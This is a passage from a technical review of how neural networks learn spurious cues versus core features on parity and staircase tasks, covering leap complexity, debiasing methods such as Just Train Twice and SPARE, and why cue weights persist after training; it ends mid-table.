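The theory also implies that the network starts learning the core feature before it has learned the cue. The gradient towards the core feature is at full strength until the network learns the cue, and at λ = 0.9 it keeps 36% of that strength afterwards. LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise find that cue weights and core weights both grow from the beginning, which they see as evidence that learning may not separate into a cue phase and a core phase.

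But early progress on a parity is small. In the simplified network with four groups of 100 bits, the relevant weights grow by only 5% in the first tenth of training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the core weights are still within logarithmic factors of their starting size when the cue comes to dominate the predictions. So the network begins learning a parity core feature at once, but makes nearly all its visible progress after it has learned the cue.

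### Why staircases have no clear phases

When the cue and core feature are both staircase functions, the overlap also shows in the network's output. Qiu and colleagues used a cue of degree 7 and a core feature of degree 14 at λ = 0.9, and tracked how well the network fitted the individual products in each function. The network learned both staircases at the same time, from the shortest products to the longest.

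This happens because the first bit of a staircase already partly predicts the label. The products x1, x1x2, x1x2x3 and so on behave like independent coin flips, since each contains a new bit. A threshold staircase of degree d is therefore a majority vote among d coin flips. Each vote counts for less as the number of votes grows, so the correlation of x1 with the whole function falls from 0.31 at degree 7 to 0.25 at degree 10 and 0.21 at degree 14. In the skewed data, the correlation between the cue's first bit and the label is somewhat lower still, because the cue is sometimes wrong.

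| Cue and core feature, λ = 0.9 | Correlation of the first cue bit with the label | Correlation of the first core bit with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Parities of degree 4 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Staircases of degree 7 and 14 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Staircases of degree 10 and 14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

(The last row includes a small correction for the imbalance of even-degree staircases.)

Gradient descent can thus start on both staircases at about the same time. In the last row, the core feature is slightly ahead at first, but the cue is still easier overall because its staircase is shorter. With the parities, by contrast, no single bit helps. The cue's gap in the initial gradient is about 16 times the core feature's, so the cue is far ahead before the core feature has any effect on the output.

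Qiu and colleagues think that staircases resemble real data more closely than parities do, because learning the simple parts of a real feature usually helps with learning the rest. But they found that several popular test datasets behave like parities, including Waterbirds, coloured digits and the usual domino images. They attribute this to cues that are much easier to learn than the core feature.

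Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, saw the same order on Waterbirds. While training a network on the full images, they recorded its outputs for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. For landbirds on land, the outputs for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds.

### Methods that use an early network

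Giving minority examples more weight would reduce a network's reliance on the cue, but most datasets don't mark which examples these are. Several methods therefore try to find them using a network trained only briefly.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first network for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on data in which these examples are repeated many times.

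*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARE, a method that clusters each class's examples by the network's outputs early in training, often after only one or two epochs. As training continues, SPARE samples more often from the smaller clusters, which should contain the minority examples.

Both methods do well on the usual test datasets. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Yang and colleagues report 91.6% and 90.3% for SPARE on the same two datasets, slightly higher than their results for a standard method that is given the true group of every training example.

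The results of Just Train Twice depend on when the first network stops training. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs. If it stops too early, its errors have little to do with the cue, and if it stops too late, it has fitted the minority examples and makes few errors to collect. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that their analysis gives a lower limit on the stopping time, because the first network must train at least until the cue determines its predictions.

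Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings using a smaller set of validation examples with known groups. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. SPARE depends less on group labels because its theory narrows the choice of epoch to the first few.

### Tests with overlapping phases

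If the phases overlap, there may be no good time to stop training the first network. To test this, Qiu and colleagues paused training after every epoch, used each method to infer the minority group, and compared the inferred group with the true one. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If the two groups are the same size, a score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the inferred examples are correct.

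The methods found the minority group on parity data and similar datasets. On the two datasets with deliberately difficult cues (the staircases of degree 10 and 14, and the cat-and-dog images), the score stayed below 0.5 throughout.

Qiu and colleagues then took the best inferred group from any epoch and trained a second network with extra copies of those examples. This did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 0.42 on the staircases and 0.53 on the images.

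Some of the debiasing attempts did harm. After debiasing, core correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.28 on the staircases and from −0.22 to 0.15 on the images, compared with 0.56 and 0.375 after ordinary training. A negative value means the network's predictions disagree with the core feature more often than they agree with it.

Overlapping phases lead to low Jaccard scores. If a network follows only the cue, its errors are exactly the minority examples, and the score is 1. Now suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the network has learned part of each feature, so it misclassifies 5% of the majority and 70% of the minority. These errors make up 4.5% and 7% of the data, respectively, so the Jaccard score is 7/(10 + 4.5), or 0.48. Even a low error rate on the majority adds many errors because the majority is nine times as large as the minority.

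However, a method can have a low Jaccard score and still help. Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply that their set of errors contained about 260 examples, a little under half of which belonged to the minority. By this estimate, the Jaccard score was about 0.3, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points.

Class sizes partly explain this. More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority, but waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training set. Repeating these examples made the class sizes more equal. When Liu and colleagues left them out, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. It hardly changed when they replaced each selected example with another from the same group.

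So some of the method's success on Waterbirds comes from balancing the classes, which doesn't require finding the examples that contradict the cue. Qiu and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests on real data. The inferred groups matched the true ones poorly on the datasets they examined, and earlier studies had found that balancing the classes often works about as well as more elaborate methods.

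### When the cue provably comes first

Yang and colleagues have a theorem that supports early inference under certain conditions. In their model, each example is the sum of a core vector, a cue vector and noise, and the core and cue vectors are all perpendicular to one another. Early in training, a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model, and both features contribute to its output in proportion to the training time. With two equally large classes, the cue contributes more than the core feature if

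(2λ − 1) × (length of the cue vector)² > (length of the core vector)².

Fazla and Hashemi prove a result of the same form for very wide networks whose weights barely move. They write β^s and β^c for the strengths of the cue and the core feature, without tying these to a particular measure. If β^s(2λ − 1) is larger than β^c, then for a period early in training the expected margin is positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example, so the loss alone separates the groups. To meet this condition, the cue must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at λ = 0.9, and more than five times as strong at λ = 0.6.

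SPARE can work under weaker conditions than Just Train Twice, which needs the cue to be strong enough to cause errors. SPARE compares only examples of the same class, and in Yang and colleagues' model the core feature adds the same amount to the output for all of them, so any systematic difference between them comes from the cue. The clusters can therefore separate even when the core feature has more influence than the cue, as long as the majority is sufficiently larger than the minority and the noise is not too strong.

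Both theorems assume that the core feature is useful to a linear model, so neither covers parities. For parities, the argument that the cue is learned first depends on the initial gradients and, for a two-bit core feature with a one-bit cue, on LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

Staircases fall between the two cases because a linear model can use their first bits but not their later products. If we use the correlations in the table above as a proxy for the strengths, the cue has a small lead with degrees 7 and 14 and none with degrees 10 and 14, the pair on which early inference failed.

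Staircases also violate the assumption that SPARE's clustering relies on. A network that has learned only the first core bit gives different outputs to examples of the same class, depending on that bit. Clusters based on these outputs will partly reflect the core feature, and the smaller cluster may not contain the minority.

Yang and colleagues also tested SPARE on a subset of ImageNet with no planted cue, training the network from random weights. By epoch 8, the clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it often classified frogs as insects. Accuracy on the minority group of frogs was 92.3% with SPARE's sampling and 80.8% with ordinary training. On a dataset of cars with two cues, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with SPARE and 55.8% with Just Train Twice, which had reduced the reliance on one cue but increased the reliance on the other.

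Fazla and Hashemi's method tries to widen the gap between the phases. They train a first network and, after each epoch, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which pushes the network further towards the cue. They freeze this network and add its log-probabilities to the output of a second one, so learning the cue again would do little to reduce the second network's loss. Summing each example's loss over training gives separate difficulty scores for the cue and the core feature. This total also indicates how much a network has to memorise the example.

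They use the two scores to choose a small training set without group labels. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on a tenth of the data chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. But giving low-loss examples extra weight strengthens whichever feature the first network learns early. If that feature is the beginning of the core feature, as could happen with the harder staircases, the first network will learn more of the core feature too, and the two scores will no longer separate the core feature from the cue.

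## When does an easier feature speed up the learning of a harder one?

An easier feature can speed up the learning of a harder one if the two share bits. If the label depends on both x1 and x1x2, a network that has learned x1 can find x2 much more easily. Staircase functions have this structure, so networks learn them much faster than parities of the same degree. A spurious cue on separate bits doesn't help the network in this way.

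Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same network, with five layers of 40 ReLU neurons, on two functions of 30-bit inputs. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity of the same ten bits. On the staircase, it learned x1 first, then x1x2, and so on up to the product of all ten bits.

### From staircases to leaps

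A function has the staircase property if every product of two or more bits with non-zero weight in the function's Fourier expansion contains a product with exactly one bit fewer that also has non-zero weight.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses a looser condition, that the products can be listed in an order where each one adds at most one new bit. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 satisfies this condition although it has no products of two or three bits. But x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3 and x4 only appear together.

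Many functions require larger jumps, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure these with the leap complexity L. For any order of the products, there is a largest number of new bits that a single product adds. L is the smallest value that this number can take when we choose the order freely. They conjecture that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about

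d^max(L−1, 1)

steps, where d is the number of input bits.

| Function | New bits at each stage | Leap L | Conjectured steps, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | d² |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 1, 2 | 2 | d |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 6 | d⁵ |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3, 3 | 3 | d² |

Adding an easier product to the target can therefore make the whole target much easier to learn, even though the harder product is still there. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features, such as kernel methods, do not benefit. They need about d³ examples for each of the first three functions and about d⁶ for each of the last two, because the number they need depends only on the function's highest degree.

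### How learning x1 creates a gradient on x2

Take one neuron with a smooth activation function σ, and suppose that the network's output is still close to zero. With the squared loss, the neuron's weight on bit x_j changes at a rate proportional to the average of

f(x) × x_j × σ′(w·x),

where f is the target, w·x is the neuron's weighted sum of the inputs, and σ′ is the slope of the activation. Each weight starts at about 1/√d, so a single bit initially has little effect on the slope.

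For the parity x1x2x3, multiplying the target by x2 leaves x1x3, so the weight on x2 grows only if the slope correlates with x1x3. For small weights, this correlation is proportional to w1w3, which is about 1/d at the start. The same applies to the other two bits, so each relevant weight grows slowly while the other two are small.

For the staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the same multiplication gives:

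- 1 + x2 + x2x3 for the weight on x1
- x1 + x1x2 + x1x3 for the weight on x2
- x1x2 + x1x3 + x1x2x3 for the weight on x3

The constant 1 in the first line makes w1 grow immediately, at a steady rate. As w1 grows, the slope begins to correlate with x1. Because x1 appears in the second line, w2 grows at a rate proportional to w1. The slope then begins to correlate with x1x2, and w3 grows at a rate proportional to w1w2.

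If the three weights start at exactly zero and we set all constants to 1, then early in training, to leading order,

w1 = t, w2 = t²/2 and w3 = t⁴/8,

where t is the training time. With the parity, all three weights would stay at zero.

The function x1 + x1x2x3 falls between these cases. The network learns x1 quickly, but the gradients on x2 and x3 are then proportional to w1(w2 + w3). The weights w2 and w3 never grow if they start at exactly zero, but if they start at about 1/√d, they grow exponentially, which takes time proportional to log d. A missing two-bit product therefore slows learning by only a logarithmic factor, which the table omits.

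### The cost of a large leap

A rough calculation in *SGD learning on neural networks* explains the exponent L − 1 for larger leaps. Suppose the network must find L new bits at once, and the weights on all of them have the same size w. Each weight then grows at a rate of w^(L−1), the same law as in Barak and colleagues' simplified network. If the weights start at 1/√d and L is at least 3, the number of steps T times the learning rate η must reach about

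ηT = d^(L/2 − 1).

Sampling noise also changes the weights. Over T steps, its effect adds up to about η√T, which must stay below the starting size of the weights:

η√T = d^(−1/2).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives √T = d^((L−1)/2), so T = d^(L−1). The learning rate must be about d^(−L/2), so a larger leap requires more steps and smaller ones.

When a function has several leaps, the network goes through several such searches, and the loss is nearly flat during each one. Once the network finds the new bits, it quickly fits the products that contain them, and the loss drops to the next plateau. Abbe and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss can still fall.

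They demonstrated this with 300 neurons, 100 input bits and the target

x1 + x1⋯x5 + x1⋯x9 + x1⋯x14.

The target function's successive leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the network learned its four products in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. When a deeper network learned a function with leaps of 1, 2 and 3, the plateaus became more pronounced as the input length increased from 50 to 400 bits. The longest search takes up most of the total time, so an easier feature helps most if it splits the largest leap.

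### Proofs and conjectures

None of the positive theorems covers ordinary SGD on an ordinary network. The proof in *The staircase property* uses a deep network with sparse random connections, trained one neuron at a time from the first layer to the last. Each neuron squares its weighted sum, which makes it easy to build longer products from shorter ones. For example, the square of x1x2 + x3 is 2 + 2x1x2x3. The theorem guarantees that the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially, but it doesn't give the exponent.

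*The merged-staircase property* gives a more precise result for a more ordinary network, which has one very wide hidden layer and learns a function of a fixed number of bits by taking small steps. If the function lacks the merged-staircase property, a number of examples proportional to d is not enough to learn it under any learning-rate schedule the theorem allows. If the function has the property, that number is almost always enough, though the proof of this part assumes that the hidden layer is trained first and the output layer afterwards.

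The exceptions come from symmetry. The function x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4 stays the same if you swap x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. Training therefore keeps the weights on x1 and x2 equal, and the weights on x3 and x4 equal, so the network cannot distinguish x1x3 from x2x3. Almost any change in the coefficients breaks the symmetry.

For larger leaps, the 2023 proof uses normally distributed inputs instead of bits and covers only nested products. It again assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, and that the hidden weights are rescaled or capped to stop them growing too large. Under these conditions, the network learns functions of leap L in about d^(L−1) steps. Proving that a smaller leap of size l takes only d^(l−1) steps also requires changing the learning rate during training and assuming that the leaps get larger. The theory doesn't establish what happens when a large leap comes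 before a small one.

The claim about ordinary SGD on bits therefore remains a conjecture. The experiment with 100 bits supports it, since it trained both layers together at a constant learning rate. A lower bound on methods that use only noisy averages of the label times a chosen function also supports it. The computation these methods need grows at least like d^L, which matches the conjectured total computing time of SGD for leaps of 2 or more. But SGD uses individual examples, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

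The leap also measures only how hard it is to find the relevant bits. If there are many, a network may find them all and still have trouble computing their product. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions in which each new product combines several earlier ones. With 16 bits, the function can contain eight products of two bits, four products of four bits, two products of eight bits and the parity of all 16.

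Networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can learn such functions efficiently, again with a special layer-by-layer procedure. Networks of fixed depth with smooth activations and limited weights cannot even approximate some of these functions well. Easier products can therefore be of little use to a network that is too shallow to build on them.

### Why a cue on separate bits does not help

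The first bit of a staircase is an imperfect predictor of the label, as a spurious cue is. In the threshold staircase of degree 3, x1 agrees with the label on 75% of inputs, the same rate as a cue with λ = 0.75. But x1 helps the network learn the rest of the function, while the cue slows the learning of the core feature.

One reason is that the cue says nothing about which bits belong to the core feature. The appendix of *Complexity Matters* gives the full gradient at initialisation for two parities. Let ξ_m be the weight of an m-bit product in the majority function, c the degree of the core feature and s the degree of the cue. For a neuron whose weights all start at +1, the gradients are, up to a common factor:

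| Bit | Formula | Value with 21 bits, c = 10, s = 4, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Core bit | ½ξ_(c−1) + (λ − ½)ξ_(s+1) | 0.0045 |
| Noise bit | ½ξ_(c+1) + (λ − ½)ξ_(s+1) | 0.0030 |
| Cue bit | ½ξ_(c+1) + (λ − ½)ξ_(s−1) | −0.0217 |

The values again leave out the factor of 0.176. The cue's term, 0.0037 here, makes up most of the gradient on a core bit. But the term is the same for every noise bit, so it cancels in the Fourier gap.

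Learning the cue does not change this. Suppose the core feature is x1x2 and the cue is x3, and a neuron's slope has come to depend on x3. The gradient on x1 depends on the label times x1, which is x2. But x2 and x3 are independent even in the skewed data, so the gradient on x1 is still zero. In the staircase, the corresponding multiplication gave x1, which the neuron had already learned, so the gradient was not zero.

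The other reason is that the cue explains a part of the label that the core feature would also explain. Let g be the easy feature, either x1 in the staircase or the cue, and suppose the network outputs z·g. With the logistic loss, the label times an example's influence on the weights is

½ × [label − tanh(z/2) × g].

Training thus continues as if the target were the label minus a multiple of the easy feature. On uniform inputs, x1 is uncorrelated with x1x2 and every other product in the staircase, so subtracting x1 does not reduce the gradient towards those products.

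A cue, by contrast, correlates with the core feature in the training data, so subtracting the cue also removes part of the core feature's signal. The share of that signal left at the best cue-only output is again 4λ(1 − λ).

### Other ways to reveal the core bits

Correlations in the inputs can also help if they involve the core bits. Suppose that all bits are independent but have an average of μ instead of 0. The covariance between a parity of degree k and each of its own bits is then

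μ^(k−1) × (1 − μ²),

while its covariance with every other bit is still zero. For a parity of degree 10, this is 0.048 at μ = 0.8 and 0.0015 at μ = 0.5. With a strong bias, a learner can therefore find the bits one at a time.

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, analyse parities under an input distribution modified to correlate the inputs with the label. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, study curricula, in which a network sees easier material before harder. A curriculum for a parity can begin with biased inputs and switch to uniform ones once the network has found the relevant bits. The outputs of a partly trained network could in principle serve the same purpose as the biased inputs, if they contain shorter products of the core bits as well as the full parity.

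Another option is to reveal part of the solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a chain of parities. The model reads 16 bits and, for each one, writes a bit Y of its own choice followed by a bit Z. Each Z must be the parity of the current input bit, the current Y and the previous Z. The model gets the full reward only if the whole chain is correct, and random guessing succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts.

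AdaBack starts by showing the model much of a correct solution and reveals less as the model improves. When only the last step is missing, a guess is right half the time. The model also finds two correct endings for the same beginning, and these differ in both Y and Z. This shows that Y affects Z, so the model only has to find the other two bits, which reduces a parity of degree 3 to one of degree 2 that takes fewer examples to learn.

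With AdaBack and 1,024 training examples, the small language model Llama 3.2 1B learned the chain in under 700 iterations. Ordinary reinforcement learning, after training on complete solutions, never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. An earlier method that reveals solutions on a fixed schedule took more than 16,000 iterations to reach a reward of 0.8.

Amani and colleagues describe their argument about degrees as simplified, and the experiment does not test it separately from other explanations. Revealing most of the solution also makes rewards far more frequent, which could by itself explain much of the gain. They found no benefit for models that had already seen most of the problem types in earlier training.

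Redundant inputs also reduce the search. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) assume that a few hidden bits determine the label and that the network sees many noisy copies of each bit. With a fixed number of hidden bits and strong enough signals, the number of examples needed to learn any function of those bits, including their parity, grows only as a power of log d.

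The copies help because their effects on a neuron's weighted sum add up. A single input bit among d has an effect of about 1/√d, but the effect of a hidden bit copied across a fixed share of the input does not shrink as d grows. The network therefore doesn't have to find a few relevant inputs among many. The theorem again assumes that the layers are trained separately, and the resources required rise steeply with the number of hidden bits. A photograph's background covers many pixels that carry similar information, and this redundancy may be one reason it is such an easy cue.

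### A cue that shares bits with the core feature

A spurious cue that contained some of the core bits would weaken the gradient like any other cue, but it would also reveal part of the answer. Qiu and colleagues keep the two sets of bits separate, though they note that a correlated feature can sometimes be harmless and informative about the core feature. Paren and LaBonte and Muthukumar also use separate bits, so none of these experiments tests the effect of sharing bits.

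In theory, for two different parities, the correlation of any product with the label follows the same rule whether or not the parities share bits. The gradient left after the network has learned the cue is also the same, at 4λ(1 − λ) of its full strength. Sharing bits should therefore change only the number of core bits that the network still has to find.

Suppose the core feature has degree 10, the cue has degree 4 and λ is 0.9:

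| Cue bits shared with the core feature | Core bits still to find | Steps suggested by the leap | Gradient left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | d⁹ | 0.36 |
| 2 | 8 | d⁷ | 0.36 |
| 4 | 6 | d⁵ | 0.36 |

For long inputs, the shorter search should easily outweigh the weaker gradient, so the cue would speed up learning. These exponents are an extrapolation, since the leap results assume uniform inputs. They are also of little use for the 20-bit inputs in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where a simple count may be more informative. Knowing four of the core bits cuts the number of candidate sets from 184,756 to 8,008. This 23-fold reduction is much larger than the 2.8-fold slowdown from the weaker gradient.

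The balance could be different when the core feature is easy and the correlation is very strong. If the core feature is x1x2 and the cue is x1, they agree exactly when x2 is +1. A correlation of λ = 0.9 means that x2 is +1 in 90% of examples, so this cue amounts to a bias in the input x2. The bit that the cue shares with the core feature lowers the leap only from 2 to 1, which saves at most a logarithmic factor. At λ = 0.99, the gradient falls to 4% of its full strength, and the cue would probably slow learning overall.

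Saturated neurons could also cancel the benefit. If the cue bits alone switch a neuron on or off, that neuron cannot help find the other core bits, even when the cue consists entirely of core bits. The network would then have to find all ten core bits with other neurons, as if the cue were separate from the core feature.

A direct test would repeat the parity experiments with 20 input bits, a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, and vary only the number of shared bits. If the network can build on the cue, the time to reach a core correlation of 0.95 should fall as the overlap grows. If separate neurons learn the two features from scratch, the overlap should make little difference. Runs at λ = 0.5 would show whether a cue with shared bits causes a smaller delay or speeds up learning.

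## Does a network stop using the cue once it has learned the core feature?

A network that has learned the core feature well usually stops following the cue in its decisions, but it rarely loses the cue altogether. Whether it still "uses" the cue depends on what one measures:

- The hidden layer may still represent the cue, so that a newly fitted last layer can predict it. Decoded cue correlation measures this.
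- The cue may still have weight in the output, so that flipping it makes the network more or less confident.
- The cue may still change decisions, so that flipping it changes the predicted label. This shows up as errors on minority examples.

A cue that changes decisions must have weight in the output, and a cue with weight in the output must be represented in the hidden layer. But the hidden layer can represent a cue that has no weight in the output, and a cue with weight in the output may not change any decisions.

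### What remains of the cue after training

Qiu and colleagues tracked a parity cue of degree 4 while the network learned a parity core feature of degree 10. At a λ of about 0.6, the decoded cue correlation and the total weight of the neurons that carried the cue both fell as the network learned the core feature. At high λ, both stayed high even after long training, in the last layer as well as the hidden layer. Regularisation, which discourages large weights, did not remove the cue either. The optimiser probably matters too, since Vasudeva and colleagues could decode much less of the cue after training with Adam than with SGD.

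In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations, the cue weights did not disappear even when the network learned the core feature. The neurons split into two groups, one with large core weights and one with large cue weights, and the core group was larger when the spurious correlation was weaker.

Qiu and colleagues found the same division in their Boolean networks. Almost all neurons that learned the cue early kept their large weights on the cue bits. In a four-layer network, core neurons mostly took input from core neurons, and cue neurons from cue neurons, in the layer below.

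In image networks, a neuron's input weights don't directly show its role. Qiu and colleagues therefore fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the cue, then counted the neurons that each layer weighted above a threshold. The last column of the table, a comparison they did not make, shows how many neurons two random sets of the same sizes would share, assuming the usual 2,048 final features of a ResNet50.

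| Dataset | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Neurons in both groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The overlap is small, but random sets would overlap about as little. The counts therefore show that a last layer can decode the two features from mostly different neurons, but they don't show that training separated the features. Removing the shared neurons changed the decoded correlations only slightly. On Waterbirds, the core correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.78 and the cue correlation from 0.83 to 0.82, and the changes on the other two datasets were below 0.04. The Boolean networks are better evidence for separation because their weights show it directly.

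If different neurons carry the two features, learning the core feature doesn't overwrite the cue, and neurons that the cue has saturated can't easily switch to the core feature. This may be why the cue fades only at low λ, where the weaker correlation produces smaller cue weights and leaves more neurons free to respond to the core bits. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why the best cue weight is not zero

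Separate neurons explain how the cue can survive, but not why the output should still give it weight. For that, Qiu and colleagues use a model with two margins. The core neurons contribute a margin γc to every example. The cue neurons add γs to the margin on majority examples and subtract γs on minority examples. The average loss is

−λ·log φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ)·log φ(γc − γs),

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as before. For a given core margin, the loss is lowest when the two groups pull equally hard on the cue neurons:

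λ·φ(−γc − γs) = (1 − λ)·φ(−γc + γs).

Each φ term is the influence of one example, which is also the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label.

If γc is 0, the best cue margin is log(λ/(1 − λ)), the cue-only output derived earlier, and a minority example has e^(γs) times the influence of a majority example. Once the network is confidently right on both groups, φ(−margin) is close to e^(−margin), and the ratio of influences becomes e^(2γs). Half the cue margin is then enough to balance the groups:

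γs → ½·log(λ/(1 − λ)).

In between, with r = λ/(1 − λ), the exact solution is

e^(γs) = [r − 1 + √((r − 1)² + 4r·e^(2γc))] / (2e^(γc)).

The network classifies minority examples correctly only when γc is larger than γs. If the cue margin is always at its best value, this happens once γc passes ½·log(2r − 1).

| λ | Best γs at γc = 0 | Best γs at γc = 2 | Best γs as γc grows without limit | γc needed to get the minority right |
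|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.30 | 2.64 |

Under the loss used by Qiu and colleagues, the best γs tends to half its starting value as γc goes to infinity. They write that it tends to zero, but only the ratio γs/γc does. Their argument that the cue persists relies on training stopping before γc becomes very large, but their conclusion holds without that assumption.

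The cue margin falls by half at every λ, so this model can't fully explain why the cue fades at 0.6 but not at 0.9. It does show that the network ends up relying little on the cue at 0.6, where the final margin is only 0.20.

The same balance explains why the slowdown in learning the core feature eases from 4λ(1 − λ) to 2√(λ(1 − λ)). When the network classifies both groups correctly and with confidence, the majority's total influence is λ·e^(−γs)·e^(−γc) and the minority's is (1 − λ)·e^(γs)·e^(−γc). With γs at half the log-odds, both equal √(λ(1 − λ))·e^(−γc). Without a correlated cue, the total influence of the two groups would be e^(−γc), so the ratio of the total with the cue to the total without it is 2√(λ(1 − λ)).

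### Correct decisions with different confidence

The balance equation implies that the network assigns the wrong label exactly λ/(1 − λ) times as much probability on a minority example as on a majority example, whatever the core margin. At λ = 0.9, it assigns nine times as much.

Suppose γc is 4 and the cue margin is at its best value of 1.12. The network classifies both groups correctly, so its core correlation is 1 and its spurious correlation is 0. But it assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.6% on majority examples and 5.3% on minority examples. If a system referred every case with less than 95% confidence to a person, it would refer every minority example and no majority examples.

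The cue can also change decisions again if the core feature becomes harder to recognise. If blurring a picture lowers the core margin from 4 to 1 and leaves the cue margin at 1.12, the network misclassifies the minority example. High accuracy on clean, balanced data is therefore weak evidence about how the network will behave on degraded data.

In the model, the core margin is the same on every input, an assumption Qiu and colleagues also make. This is reasonable for a parity that the network has fully learned, but not for a partly learned staircase, where the core margin is large on some inputs and small on others. On the inputs with a small margin, the cue can still determine the predicted label.

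### How slowly the cue loses influence

Even the fall by half can take a long time. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the core margin has reached 5, while the cue margin is still 2.2. The gradient now reduces the cue margin, but it is about 80 times weaker than the one that built up the cue at the start of training. The network is already fairly confident on every example, so each one contributes little to the gradient.

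Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, analyse this problem in linear classifiers. In their simplest dataset, each example has two inputs, each either +1 or −1. One is the core feature, which always equals the label, and the other is a cue that equals the label with probability λ. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue, and gradient descent approaches it as training time goes to infinity.

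For finite times, they solve the training exactly, with very small steps, weights that start at zero and the exponential loss e^(−margin), which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. After training time t,

core weight + cue weight = log(1 + 2λt),

core weight − cue weight = log(1 + 2(1 − λ)t).

The cue weight rises towards ½·log(λ/(1 − λ)), the same limit as in the two-margin model, and never falls. The cue loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic. At λ = 0.9, the formulas give:

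| Training time t | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.9 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

Late in training, halving the ratio takes the square of the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same 1/log t rate for a wider class of linear tasks, in which the core feature has many dimensions but looks the same in the majority and the minority. Stronger correlations make the decay slower. (Their upper bound for the logistic loss has the log-odds upside down, which looks like a misprint, since it would make the bound negative.)

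They also tested whether the group sizes alone have this effect in neural networks. They made a dataset in which every image appears once with the cue matching its label and once with the cue contradicting it, then repeated the matching images until there were ten for each contradicting one. Repeating images changes how often the cue is right but not which examples a network has to separate. The networks trained on the repeated images were more vulnerable to changes in the cue at test time, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

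In ordinary datasets, another effect can preserve the cue even after unlimited training. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. A linear classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority of examples and the core features mainly for the few exceptions. Their lower bound on the cue's contribution depends on the ratio between the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone and the size needed to fit the whole dataset. If this ratio is 0.1, the cue contributes at least 0.37 of the required margin of 1, ignoring some small terms. In this case the cue does not fade even relative to the core feature.

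### Retraining the last layer

If the hidden layer represents both features, one can reduce the cue's influence without training the whole network again. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network as usual on the skewed data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every combination of label and cue.

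In the two-margin model, step 3 sets λ to 0.5 for the last layer, which makes the best cue margin zero. The hidden layer still represents the cue, but giving it weight in the output no longer helps.

Qiu and colleagues measured this change in their Boolean networks. The table gives the average last-layer weight of core neurons and cue neurons.

| Task | Last layer | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Ratio |
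|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
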